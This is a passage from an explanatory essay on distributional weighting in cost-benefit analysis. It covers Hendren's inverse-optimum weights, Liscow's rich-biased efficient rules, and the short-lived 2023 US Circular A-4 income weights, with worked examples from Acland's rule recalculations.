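The argument also holds only if a programme's benefits follow income. If a programme instead benefits people with a talent for earning, whether or not they use it, a matching tax would still have to fall on income, because the tax office can't see talent. Talented people could then keep the benefit and avoid the tax by working less. A related problem arises when a programme makes free time more attractive. If a public golf course tempts people to work less, there may be a case for charging golfers more than the course costs. Kaplow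 and Shavell accept such exceptions, which depend on how an activity affects work, not on whether rich people enjoy it.

An income tax also can't compensate for differences between people with the same income. If half the poor residents never go to parks, changing the income tax won't move money to them from the half who do. Suppose two programmes have equal total benefits and each reaches a random half of every income group, but one mainly helps the rich and the other mainly helps the poor. Hylland and Zeckhauser conclude that a utilitarian government that can adjust taxes should choose the one that mainly helps the rich, because the risk of being left out harms them less.

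In the earlier example of tickets, the planner could see only people's bids. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) give the planner an income tax as well, and let people differ in both earning ability and tastes. They find conditions on those tastes under which the planner should leave the markets for goods alone and redistribute only through the tax.

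By far the most important condition is that governments actually adjust taxes. Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that a society chooses all its programmes and taxes in one decision, and they concede that "Real-life politics is of course not like this." They say that if a government decides on taxes and programmes separately, a group that wants to help the poor should pursue that aim in both decisions. A city that builds the rich neighbourhood's park but leaves taxes alone carries out only half of the economist's plan, and so counts rich residents four times as much as poor ones.

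Kaplow and Shavell consider the argument that courts should help the poor because legislatures do too little, but they doubt that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing. If legislators always undid the courts' redistribution, a rule that favoured the poor would only create waste. But legislators that attentive would also compensate the poor for efficient rules that hurt them, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

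### What it costs to move a dollar

A government can't move money between income groups dollar for dollar, because people change what they earn when taxes change. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, estimates the cost of such transfers from all American income tax returns for 2012. When the government cuts the top tax rate, high earners report more income, and the tax on that income recovers part of the cost, so giving a rich person $1 costs the government only about 65 cents. Low earners receive money through the earned income tax credit, a subsidy to their wages. Some of them change how much they earn to get a larger credit, so giving a poor person $1 costs about $1.15. Taking $1 from the poor would let the government give the rich about $1.77.

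Hendren multiplies each person's gains and losses by the cost of giving $1 to someone at that income. These distributional weights fall from 1.15 at the bottom to 0.65 at the top, and pass 1 at an income of about $43,000. Economists call them inverse-optimum weights because they derive them by working backwards from the tax system to the values that would justify it. Suppose a planner has set taxes as well as possible according to the planner's own values. The planner could spend $1.15 to give $1 to a poor person, or 65 cents to give $1 to a rich one. If neither change would improve matters, the planner must value a dollar to the poor person 1.77 times as much as a dollar to the rich one.

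Suppose the two neighbourhoods are at the top and bottom of the income distribution. With Hendren's weights, the rich neighbourhood's park is worth $1.3 million, still more than it costs, while the poor neighbourhood's is worth $575,000, still less than it costs. The second park fails this test because the government could do as much for the poor residents by spending $575,000 on tax credits.

The weights do not change the city's decision. They also still count the well-being of rich residents about 2.3 times as much as that of poor residents, because a dollar does four times as much good in the poor neighbourhood but gets only 1.77 times the weight there.

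The estimates depend on how strongly people respond to taxes. For most taxpayers, Hendren assumes earnings rise by 0.3 percent when the share they keep of each additional dollar rises by 1 percent. A stronger response widens the gap between the weights. In the main estimate, no income group's weight is more than twice another's, though the weight rises a little within the top 1 percent. Hendren also uses the weights to adjust figures for economic growth. Average American household income rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012. If the government had used taxes to share the gains equally, the rise would have been about $15,000, because the redistribution would have used up the rest.

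### Whose values the weights express

Hendren's weights would describe the values of a legislature that chose the tax schedule to maximise a weighted sum of people's gains. But a tax code results from bargains, lobbying and habits, and possibly no legislator holds those values. If rich people have too much influence on taxes, weights taken from the tax code will reflect that influence.

Hendren's argument doesn't require anyone to hold these values, because the weights also work as prices and can change even when nobody's values do. If rich people find better ways to hide income whenever taxes rise, taxing them raises less money, so helping the poor at the expense of the rich costs more, and the weights shift towards the poor. If earnings never responded to taxes, every weight on dollars would be 1, however unequal the country was, and the weights on people's welfare would be Negishi's.

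The weights are useful as prices. If a policy's weighted total is negative, the government could do better for everybody by changing taxes instead, so there is good reason to reject the policy. If the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers through the tax system, even after counting the cost of doing so, as Hicks had wanted economists to do. If the winners don't compensate them, Hendren says it is unclear whether the policy is desirable.

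### Weights chosen for fairness

An economist who doesn't want to take weights from the tax code can choose them directly. Utilitarian weights depend only on how much good a dollar does, and some economists find them too narrow. If taxes had no effect on work, a utilitarian would redistribute income until everyone had the same amount. In a presentation, Saez and Stantcheva (2014) complained that the standard approach can't distinguish earned income from luck.

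Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, propose weighting each person's dollars according to what society considers fair. A libertarian might give more weight to people who already pay a lot of tax, and someone concerned with poverty might count only people below the poverty line. The weights could also depend on how much a person would have worked without taxes. On this approach, a tax system is optimal if no small change that leaves revenue the same would increase the weighted total of gains and losses.

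Sher (2021) proves in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that ranking tax policies by such weights can produce a cycle, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. An invented example shows how. Suppose the weight on a person's dollars is 3 if she consumes $18,000, 2 if she consumes $20,000 and 1 if she consumes $22,000. Anna works short hours and consumes $18,000, while Ben consumes $20,000. The government makes four changes.

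1. It moves $100 from Ben to Anna. This is an improvement, because her gain counts as 300 and his loss as 200.
2. It replaces a tax on Anna's additional earnings with a subsidy, and adjusts a fixed charge so that her total tax stays the same. She works longer and consumes about $22,000. The extra consumption exactly makes up for the lost free time, so she is no better or worse off.
3. It moves $100 from Anna to Ben. This is also an improvement, because his gain counts as 200 and her loss as only 100.
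4. It restores Anna's old tax schedule, which again leaves her no better or worse off.

Everyone is back where they started after two improvements and no setbacks, so the weights imply that the starting point is better than itself. Utilitarian weights avoid this because they depend on how well off Anna is, counting her free time, and the second and fourth changes don't affect how well off she is. Sher proves that these circles appear exactly when the weights don't have an essentially utilitarian form. Those are the cases where the new approach is supposed to add something.

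Sher still thinks economists should take values such as fairness seriously, but doubts that weights on dollars can express them. Someone who cares about fairness might accept a fairer policy even if it makes everyone slightly worse off, but that policy would count as a loss under any set of positive weights on people's gains. Critics of efficiency can't safely replace its weights with whichever ones seem fair in each case, because the resulting choices may contradict one another, as choices based on the compensation test sometimes do.

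### Laundromats, houses and buses

Liscow gives a political reply to the tax argument, which is that defenders of efficiency say governments should adjust taxes to compensate the losers but rarely say that they do. Liscow therefore assumes that distributional effects "stick", so that a policy that hurts the poor doesn't lead to larger transfers to them. Liscow then asks which efficient rules favour the rich because of how efficiency is measured, and sorts the rules by whether people would pay more for the thing at stake as they get richer.

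A factory can stop its smoke by installing filters for $5,000. Otherwise, the smoke blows over a laundromat, whose owner has to spend $10,000 on an air purifier. The efficient rule makes the factory liable, so it installs the filters. The laundromat owner's wealth makes no difference, because avoiding a $10,000 bill is worth $10,000 to anybody. Liscow calls rules like this neutral and finds them mostly where businesses are dividing up profits.

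Suppose the smoke blows over a house instead, and makes the owner ill without affecting what she earns. A rich owner would pay $10,000 for clean air, so the efficient rule makes the factory liable, and it installs the filters. A poor owner would pay only $2,500, because she has more urgent uses for her money. The filters cost more than that, so the efficient rule lets the factory pollute and she gets nothing. This rule is rich-biased, and so are efficient rules about most of what governments provide, including parks, safe roads and medical research.

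A few efficient rules are poor-biased. A state might find that a poor city would pay more than a rich one for additional buses, because people in the rich city drive. But such rules are rare, because the benefit has to fall with income faster than the value of a dollar does. If a rich person has four times a poor person's income and ε is 1, the poor person will bid more for a bus route only if it does the rich person less than a quarter as much good as it does the poor person. Even within transport, the rich would pay more for roads and airports.

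Liscow makes clear that his "neutral" does not mean neutral about welfare. Suppose the smoke would cost a poor laundromat owner only $4,000, while filters would cost a rich factory owner $5,000. The efficient rule now allows the smoke. If a dollar matters four times as much to the laundromat owner as to the factory owner, the smoke does about three times as much harm as good.

Hicks hoped that gains and losses would even out over many decisions. That is plausible under neutral rules, but under rich-biased rules the same people tend to lose each time. Neutral rules also leave more money in the economy. In the first laundromat case, for example, a $5,000 expense replaces a $10,000 one. Rich-biased rules instead increase the total that people would be willing to pay, which nobody can spend or invest.

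### One park or many

If the city can afford only one park, and taxes won't adjust to offset its effects on rich and poor, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either neighbourhood, because the park would add the same well-being in either. If there is any chance that taxes will adjust, the rich neighbourhood is the better choice, because a park there produces a surplus that taxes could share with the poor. Liscow's argument about welfare is stronger when the city has many parks to distribute, because a tenth park in one neighbourhood probably does less good than a first park in the other.

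Liscow illustrates this with two towns of equal size. Each resident of Richtown has an income of $9, and each resident of Poortown has $1. The air in each town has one unit of cleanliness, and a new technology provides ten more units to divide between them. Utility is the logarithm of income plus the logarithm of cleanliness. The table shows three ways to divide the ten units. For each, it also shows the share of income that people would give up to have that division instead of the efficient one, if they didn't know which town they would live in.

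| Division of the ten units | Total utility | Share of income people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient: all to Richtown | 2.00 | |
| Five each | 2.51 | 45% |
| Five each, and the towns may trade | 2.80 | 61% |

When the towns can trade, Poortown sells some of its clean air to Richtown, and incomes end up at $7 and $3. The last row fits the economists' view that poor people often need cash more than what the government gives them. It also shows that a government can sometimes provide the cash without changing taxes, by giving poor people a right they are allowed to sell.

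The efficient division is so lopsided partly because Liscow values clean air by what people would need to be paid to go without it. Valuing it instead by what they would pay to have it gives Richtown eight units and Poortown two. Total utility is then about 2.39, still less than under an equal division.

### Whether governments compensate the losers

There are good reasons to expect distributional effects to persist. Many people can block a new American law, most voters don't follow the details of policy, and small groups with a lot at stake often organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Delay also makes compensation less valuable. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 46 cents today. Kaplow has suggested, however, that politics may settle on a certain amount of redistribution, so that policies as a whole leave the distribution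 roughly unchanged over time.

There is little direct evidence. Liscow found that after state courts ordered more spending on schools, which mostly benefited the poor, states did not offset the benefit through other spending or taxes, even decades later. But Richard Boylan and Naci Mocan found that when courts ordered states to spend more on prisons, spending on cash welfare fell, so poor people seem to have paid for the improvements. Liscow concludes that little is known and does not take a side.

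Both studies follow court orders, and neither tests whether governments compensate the poor after spending money on a project for the rich, like the park. The school study supports the idea that distributional effects last, but the effect that lasted helped the poor. It suggests that courts can sometimes redistribute without the legislature taking the money back, which Kaplow and Shavell doubted. The prison study is evidence that a legislature can make poor people pay for a reform that seems to cost them nothing.

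Without better evidence, Liscow recommends asking whether each efficient rule is rich-biased and whether anyone is likely to offset its effects. A legislature can change taxes when it passes a law, but a court or an agency usually can't. If a rule is rich-biased and nobody is likely to offset its effects, Liscow would replace it with one that treats rich and poor alike, such as similar parks in both neighbourhoods. This is a reasonable second choice when cash isn't an option, provided poor residents don't have to pay for a park they value at half its cost.

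Liscow applies the test to the US Department of Transportation. Its 2016 guidance valued an hour saved by travellers on planes and high-speed trains more than an hour saved by other intercity travellers, because the first group has higher incomes. Cities and states that applied for certain federal grants had to use these values, so an airport could score better than a bus station that saved as many hours. This would be largely unobjectionable if travellers paid for the improvements through their fares, but the federal government rarely recovers its money. Republicans opposed to larger transfers had controlled the House of Representatives since 2011, so there was no reason to expect Congress to compensate the bus passengers. Liscow argues that the Obama administration should therefore have valued everybody's time equally.

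## The American rule that weighted dollars by income, 2023 to 2025

An official who can't change taxes can still treat rich and poor alike by multiplying every dollar a person gains or loses by a weight that depends on that person's income. For fifteen months, the American government told its regulators they could do this. Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. They follow Circular A-4, a guide issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

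In the 2003 version of the Circular, OMB told agencies to add up costs and benefits in dollars and to describe separately who would gain and who would lose. Officials could consider the description, but nobody's income affected the total. OMB replaced this version in November 2023, under President Biden. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, report that the new version let agencies decide when to weight dollars by income and recommended an ε of 1.4. An agency that used weights still had to publish the ordinary total. It could treat the weighted total as its main estimate unless that total was less informative about the regulation's effects on welfare. OMB called the ordinary total "traditionally weighted", which avoids the suggestion that it has no weights, a suggestion Fleurbaey and Hammitt objected to.

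OMB gave its reasons in a companion guide to federal spending, *Circular A-94* (2023). OMB wrote that cost-benefit analysis "often assumes that everyone values a marginal dollar of costs or benefits equally", and suggested correcting for this with weights based on the falling marginal utility of income. The office, which tells agencies how to do these analyses, thus acknowledged an assumption that critics accuse economists of hiding.

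The new Circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025. On January 31, President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an order directing OMB to revoke the new version and restore the old one. OMB did so on February 12, according to the White House list of memoranda. Robinson dates the withdrawal to January, when Trump ordered it, but the Circular remained in force until February. In April, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also replaced the guide to federal spending with its 1992 version.

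Trump's order also required agencies to identify ten regulations to repeal for every new one they proposed, and to keep the net cost of that year's new rules and repeals well below zero. This limit applies only to costs, so changing the weights on a rule's benefits could not help the rule meet it.

### The weight on a dollar

The 2023 guides used the formula that Prest and colleagues applied to whole countries:

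*weight on a person's dollars = (median income ÷ the person's income)^ε.*

Agencies would usually apply the weights to groups, using each group's median income. Someone with the national median income has a weight of 1. The table shows the weights at three other incomes if the national median is $80,000, close to the actual median for American households.

| Income | Weight if ε is 1.2 | Weight if ε is 1.4 | Weight if ε is 2 |
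|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 16 |
| $40,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| $160,000 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Suppose a rule costs each person on $160,000 a year $100 and gives each person on $40,000 a $20 benefit, and the two groups are the same size. Without weights, the rule produces a net loss of $80 for each pair of people, one from each group. With the Circular's ε of 1.4, the benefit counts as about $53 and the cost as about $38, so the rule passes.

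Economists estimate ε partly from the insurance people buy. Suppose someone with $80,000 has a one in ten chance of losing half of it. The expected loss is $4,000, but she will pay more than that for full insurance because a dollar matters more to her after a large loss. She will pay up to about $5,700 if ε is 1.2, $6,000 if it is 1.4, and $7,300 if it is 2. An economist who knows the most she will pay can work backwards to ε.

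Saving provides similar evidence. A person who expects to be richer later has less reason to save, so she needs a higher return to do it. Suppose she discounts the future by 1 percent a year out of impatience, can earn 3.8 percent on her savings, and chooses to let her consumption grow by 2 percent a year. Subtracting the 1 percent for impatience from the 3.8 percent return leaves 2.8 percent, and dividing that by the 2 percent growth rate gives an ε of 1.4.

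*Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland 2025) cites a recent analysis that pools many estimates of ε and suggests a range of 1.2 to 2.0. OMB defended 1.4 as the result of the most comprehensive recent survey of the evidence, but allowed agencies to use another value if it suited a particular regulation better. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, also provides for weights, and its 2022 edition used an ε of 1.3. At half the median income, that gives a weight of about 2.5, close to the American 2.6.

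The range of estimates matters more at lower incomes. In the insurance example, moving from 1.2 to 2 changes what someone would pay to avoid a $40,000 loss by only about $1,600. The same change raises the weight on a person with $20,000 from about 5 to 16. A modest error in measuring how people insure themselves can therefore triple the weight on a poor person's dollar.

Hammitt's objection to inferring ε from one person's choices applies here too. To get weights from such evidence, OMB had to assume that two people with the same income gain equally from a dollar, and that the value of a dollar falls from a poor person to a rich one just as it would for one person whose income rose by the same amount.

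The Circular also used its ε of 1.4 to value risks, but not to discount the future. Febrizio and colleagues note that the draft had discussed a discount rate based on impatience and growing incomes, and that the final version used 2 percent instead, based on the return on government bonds. With an ε of 1.4, expected growth in consumption of 2 percent a year would imply a rate of at least 2.8 percent. On that forecast, the Circular allowed for falling marginal utility when it compared rich and poor people today, but not fully when it compared people today with their richer descendants. Stanton had found the opposite inconsistency in climate models.

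### Correcting for income and favouring the worse off

The weights favour moving money to poorer people, and opponents described them as a turn from efficiency to redistribution. But if 1.4 is the right value for ε, the weights favour such transfers only because they count everyone's welfare equally.

Someone who thinks the worse off deserve extra priority would need a second factor. Suppose she believes that ε is 1.4, which gives a person on half the median income a weight of 2.6, and that a gain in welfare to that person matters about one and a half times as much as the same gain to a person on the median. She multiplies 2.6 by 1.5 and gets a weight of about 4. Another analyst who thinks everyone's welfare matters equally, but that ε is 2, also gets 4, even though the two disagree about both the value of ε and whether the worse off deserve priority. An agency could avoid this confusion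 by reporting the two factors separately, in line with Acland and Greenberg's distinction between utility-weights and equity-weights.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) in Washington welcomed the 2023 Circular for fixing "a clear empirical flaw", the failure to account for the declining marginal utility of income. EPI is partly right. How steeply the value of a dollar falls as income rises is at least partly an empirical question, and few economists who have studied it think the value doesn't fall at all. But counting one person's satisfaction the same as another's is the ethical assumption that Robbins asked economists to acknowledge, and better data would not remove it.

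### Two rules recalculated

Few agencies had used the weights before OMB withdrew them. Daniel Acland, who worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2024, took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He has since applied weights to several rules that agencies proposed that year, using a method that doesn't require knowing each household's gain or loss in dollars.

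Suppose a rule raises the price of a cosmetic by 10 cents an ounce. One household buys three ounces and has a weight of 2.6, and another buys one ounce and has a weight of 0.4. Together they pay 40 cents more, which counts as 82 cents once weighted. If the price rises by 20 cents instead, both figures double, so the weighted cost is still about twice the unweighted one. An analyst can therefore work out this ratio, which Acland calls a population weight, from purchases alone and then multiply it by the agency's own estimate of the total cost.

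The FDA proposed testing cosmetics that contain talc for asbestos. Acland and a co-author used household purchase records and assumed that each household would bear costs in proportion to the amount it bought. The population weight was 1.397 for the benefits to consumers and 1.957 for their costs. The weight was higher for costs because poorer consumers bore a larger share of the costs than of the benefits. Acland gives the example of a hypothetical rule with $10 million in benefits to consumers and $9 million in costs to them. Weighting raises the benefits to about $14.0 million and the costs to about $17.6 million, which turns a net gain of $1 million into a net loss of $3.6 million.

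In Acland's estimates, weighting barely changed the total cost of regulation to companies, which weakens the view that the weights are a device for approving more regulation. Acland had expected these costs to fall on rich shareholders and shrink once weighted. Costs to household shareholders did shrink, with a population weight of 0.447. But nonprofit organisations own almost 40 percent of American shares, and their losses eventually reach the people they serve. Acland assumed these people are spread evenly across the population, which gives a weight of 2.044. For all owners together, including pension funds, the weight was 1.032, so a dollar of cost to companies counted about as much as a dollar of cost to someone on the median income.

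A loss spread evenly over the whole population counts about double because weights rise much further above 1 for poor people than they fall below it for rich ones. With an ε of 1.4, three people with half the median income, the median and twice the median have weights of 2.6, 1 and 0.38, which average 1.3. The figure of 2.044 therefore depends on the loss being spread evenly, and it would be too high if nonprofits such as private universities mainly serve people who are better off.

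In the second rule, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed requiring employers to protect workers from heat. Acland had no list of the affected workers and instead picked out people in a large census survey whose occupation, industry and state would expose them to a lot of heat, then assumed that they would benefit in proportion to their exposure.

| | In dollars | Population weight | Weighted |
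|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to workers | $9.2 billion | 1.019 | $9.4 billion |
| Costs to consumers and owners | $7.8 billion | 0.938 | $7.3 billion |
| Benefits ÷ costs | 1.18 | | 1.29 |

The change was much smaller than Acland had expected, because workers exposed to heat don't mostly live in very poor households and the people who would pay aren't especially rich. The weight on costs combines 1.047 for consumers, who would pay higher prices, with 0.852 for the firms' owners, and assumes that consumers would bear an estimated 44 percent of the cost. If consumers bore the whole cost, the ratio would be about 1.15, and if owners did, about 1.41. The rule passes in every case, so disagreement about who pays need not delay a decision on it.

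As with cleaner air, weighting the value of preventing deaths corrects for income a second time if every life already has the same money value. An analyst who applied the Circular's weights to that value would count saving a worker on $40,000 about seven times as much as saving one on $160,000. She could leave lives unweighted while weighting everything else, but this is consistent only if the money value of a life rises by 1.4 percent for every 1 percent rise in income. The choice hardly matters for the heat rule, because the weight on the workers' benefits is close to 1.

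### Poor data and very large weights

Analysts often know only how many of the people affected fall into each of a few income groups. Using the weight at a group's midpoint income can then give the group too little weight. If incomes in a group are spread evenly from $20,000 to $60,000, the weight at the midpoint of $40,000 is 2.6, but the average weight across the group is 3.1, because the weights rise so quickly towards the bottom.

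Using income before taxes and benefits has the opposite effect. Suppose benefits and tax credits raise a poor household's income from $20,000 to $28,000, while taxes reduce the median household's income from $80,000 to $70,000. The poor household's weight is 7.0 if calculated before taxes and benefits, but 3.6 if calculated after them. Acland thinks leaving this uncorrected undermines the legitimacy of weighting. Household size also matters, since $40,000 goes further for one person than for a family of five.

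Acland argues that surveys of individual households solve most of these problems, though each survey brings its own assumptions, such as that nonprofits' benefits are spread evenly. Glenn Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, a review of the draft Circular commissioned by OMB, also warned that data on some groups are thin. As Acland says, ordinary cost-benefit analysis relies on assumptions that are just as rough. But unlike ordinary analysis, weighted analysis requires analysts to find out who ultimately pays for a regulation, which can take a lot of work.

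Even with perfect data, the formula produces extreme weights at extreme incomes. With an ε of 1.4, someone on a tenth of the median income has a weight of 25, and someone on ten times the median has a weight of 0.04. A loss of $100 to the first would outweigh a gain of $60,000 to the second. Acland and Greenberg worry that a policy's effects on a few very poor people could outweigh its effects on everyone else and discredit the method. They recommend limiting the weights, and Acland uses a maximum of 5 and a minimum of 0.2. The maximum applies to incomes below about $14,000 a year and the minimum to incomes above about $140,000, after taxes, benefits and an adjustment for household size. About 85 percent of American households have incomes between those two amounts.

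The caps bring back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove. A person with a tenth of the median income would need a weight of 25 for their welfare to count equally, so a weight of 5 makes it count a fifth as much as a median-income person's. Someone with ten times the median income would need a weight of 0.04, so a weight of 0.2 makes their welfare count five times as much. The richer person's welfare therefore counts 25 times as much as the poorer person's, compared with about 630 times without any weights.

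Acland admits that the caps are arbitrary, but says that economists know little about the value of a dollar outside this range, which seems a good reason to have caps. A very low income in a survey may also belong to a student or to a retired person living on savings, and a weight of 25 would then be much too high. Acland cares less about which caps analysts use than about getting them to agree on the same ones, so that people can compare one agency's results with another's.

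### Judgments inside the total

Some critics agreed that a dollar matters more to a poor person but opposed adjusting the total for this. According to one comment on the draft, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), weights lead officials to believe that their choice rests on science alone, although "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". In another comment for the Center, Howard Beales objects to an approach that "cloaks policy judgments in seemingly technical modeling choices".

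Both complaints apply equally to the ordinary total, where the weights are harder to notice because there is no formula. The complaint about false precision is stronger. An official who reads that a rule has weighted net benefits of $13.6 million may not realise that ε could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2, and that the figure might turn negative within that range. Agencies could publish results for several values of ε, as careful analysts already do with discount rates.

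Blomquist thought weighted figures should only supplement the ordinary ones, because readers can't tell from a single combined number how much of the result comes from efficiency and how much from distribution. For example, one rule might bring people on the median income a net gain of $10 million, while another costs people with incomes of $160,000 a total of $50 million and brings people with incomes of $40,000 only $11 million. With the Circular's weights, both rules have a net gain of about $10 million, although the second has an unweighted net loss of $39 million. OMB's requirement to publish both totals largely answers this objection, because an official who saw the $39 million loss beside the $10 million weighted gain would know that the rule showed a gain only because of the weights.

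Beales also predicted that the approach would lead to "repeated revisions to the A4 as the political winds blow". Trump revoked the Circular within two years. *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*, in E&E News, quotes Susan Dudley, who ran the White House's regulatory office under George W. Bush and approved of the revocation. She said the 2023 revisions "politicized regulatory analysis" and abandoned principles that had lasted through several administrations.

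Stable rules let analysts compare regulations from different decades and give agencies time to collect the data they need. But a method can last because both parties find it convenient, so twenty years of weighting every dollar equally is not evidence that a dollar does the same good for everyone.

### Wasteful ways of helping

Weighting by income can also lead an analyst to protect less property. Suppose a flood wall can protect either $1 million of belongings owned by people with incomes of $160,000 or $200,000 of belongings owned by people with incomes of $40,000. With an ε of 1.4, the weighted values are about $380,000 and $530,000, so the analyst puts the wall on the poorer side, and a flood destroys $800,000 more property than it would have if the wall were on the richer side.

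Defenders of the income tax would rather protect the richer side and pay the poorer one through the tax system. Under the Circular's weights, though, a rule would pass if it took $100 from someone on $160,000 and delivered only $15 to someone on $40,000, wasting the other $85. On Hendren's estimates, taking $100 from people at the very top through the income tax would deliver about $56 to people at the bottom. Because the weighted test compares a rule with doing nothing, it can approve one that does much less for poor people than a tax change would.

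If Congress won't change taxes, doing nothing is the right comparison, and the wasteful rule may still do more good than harm. Even then the calculation is incomplete, because the Circular's weights ignored that such rules can discourage work. An agency could estimate this loss from the same evidence on taxes that Hendren used and add it to the costs. In the example, the $15 benefit counts as about $40 and the cost as about $38, so a further loss of $6 to the person on $160,000 would make the rule fail.
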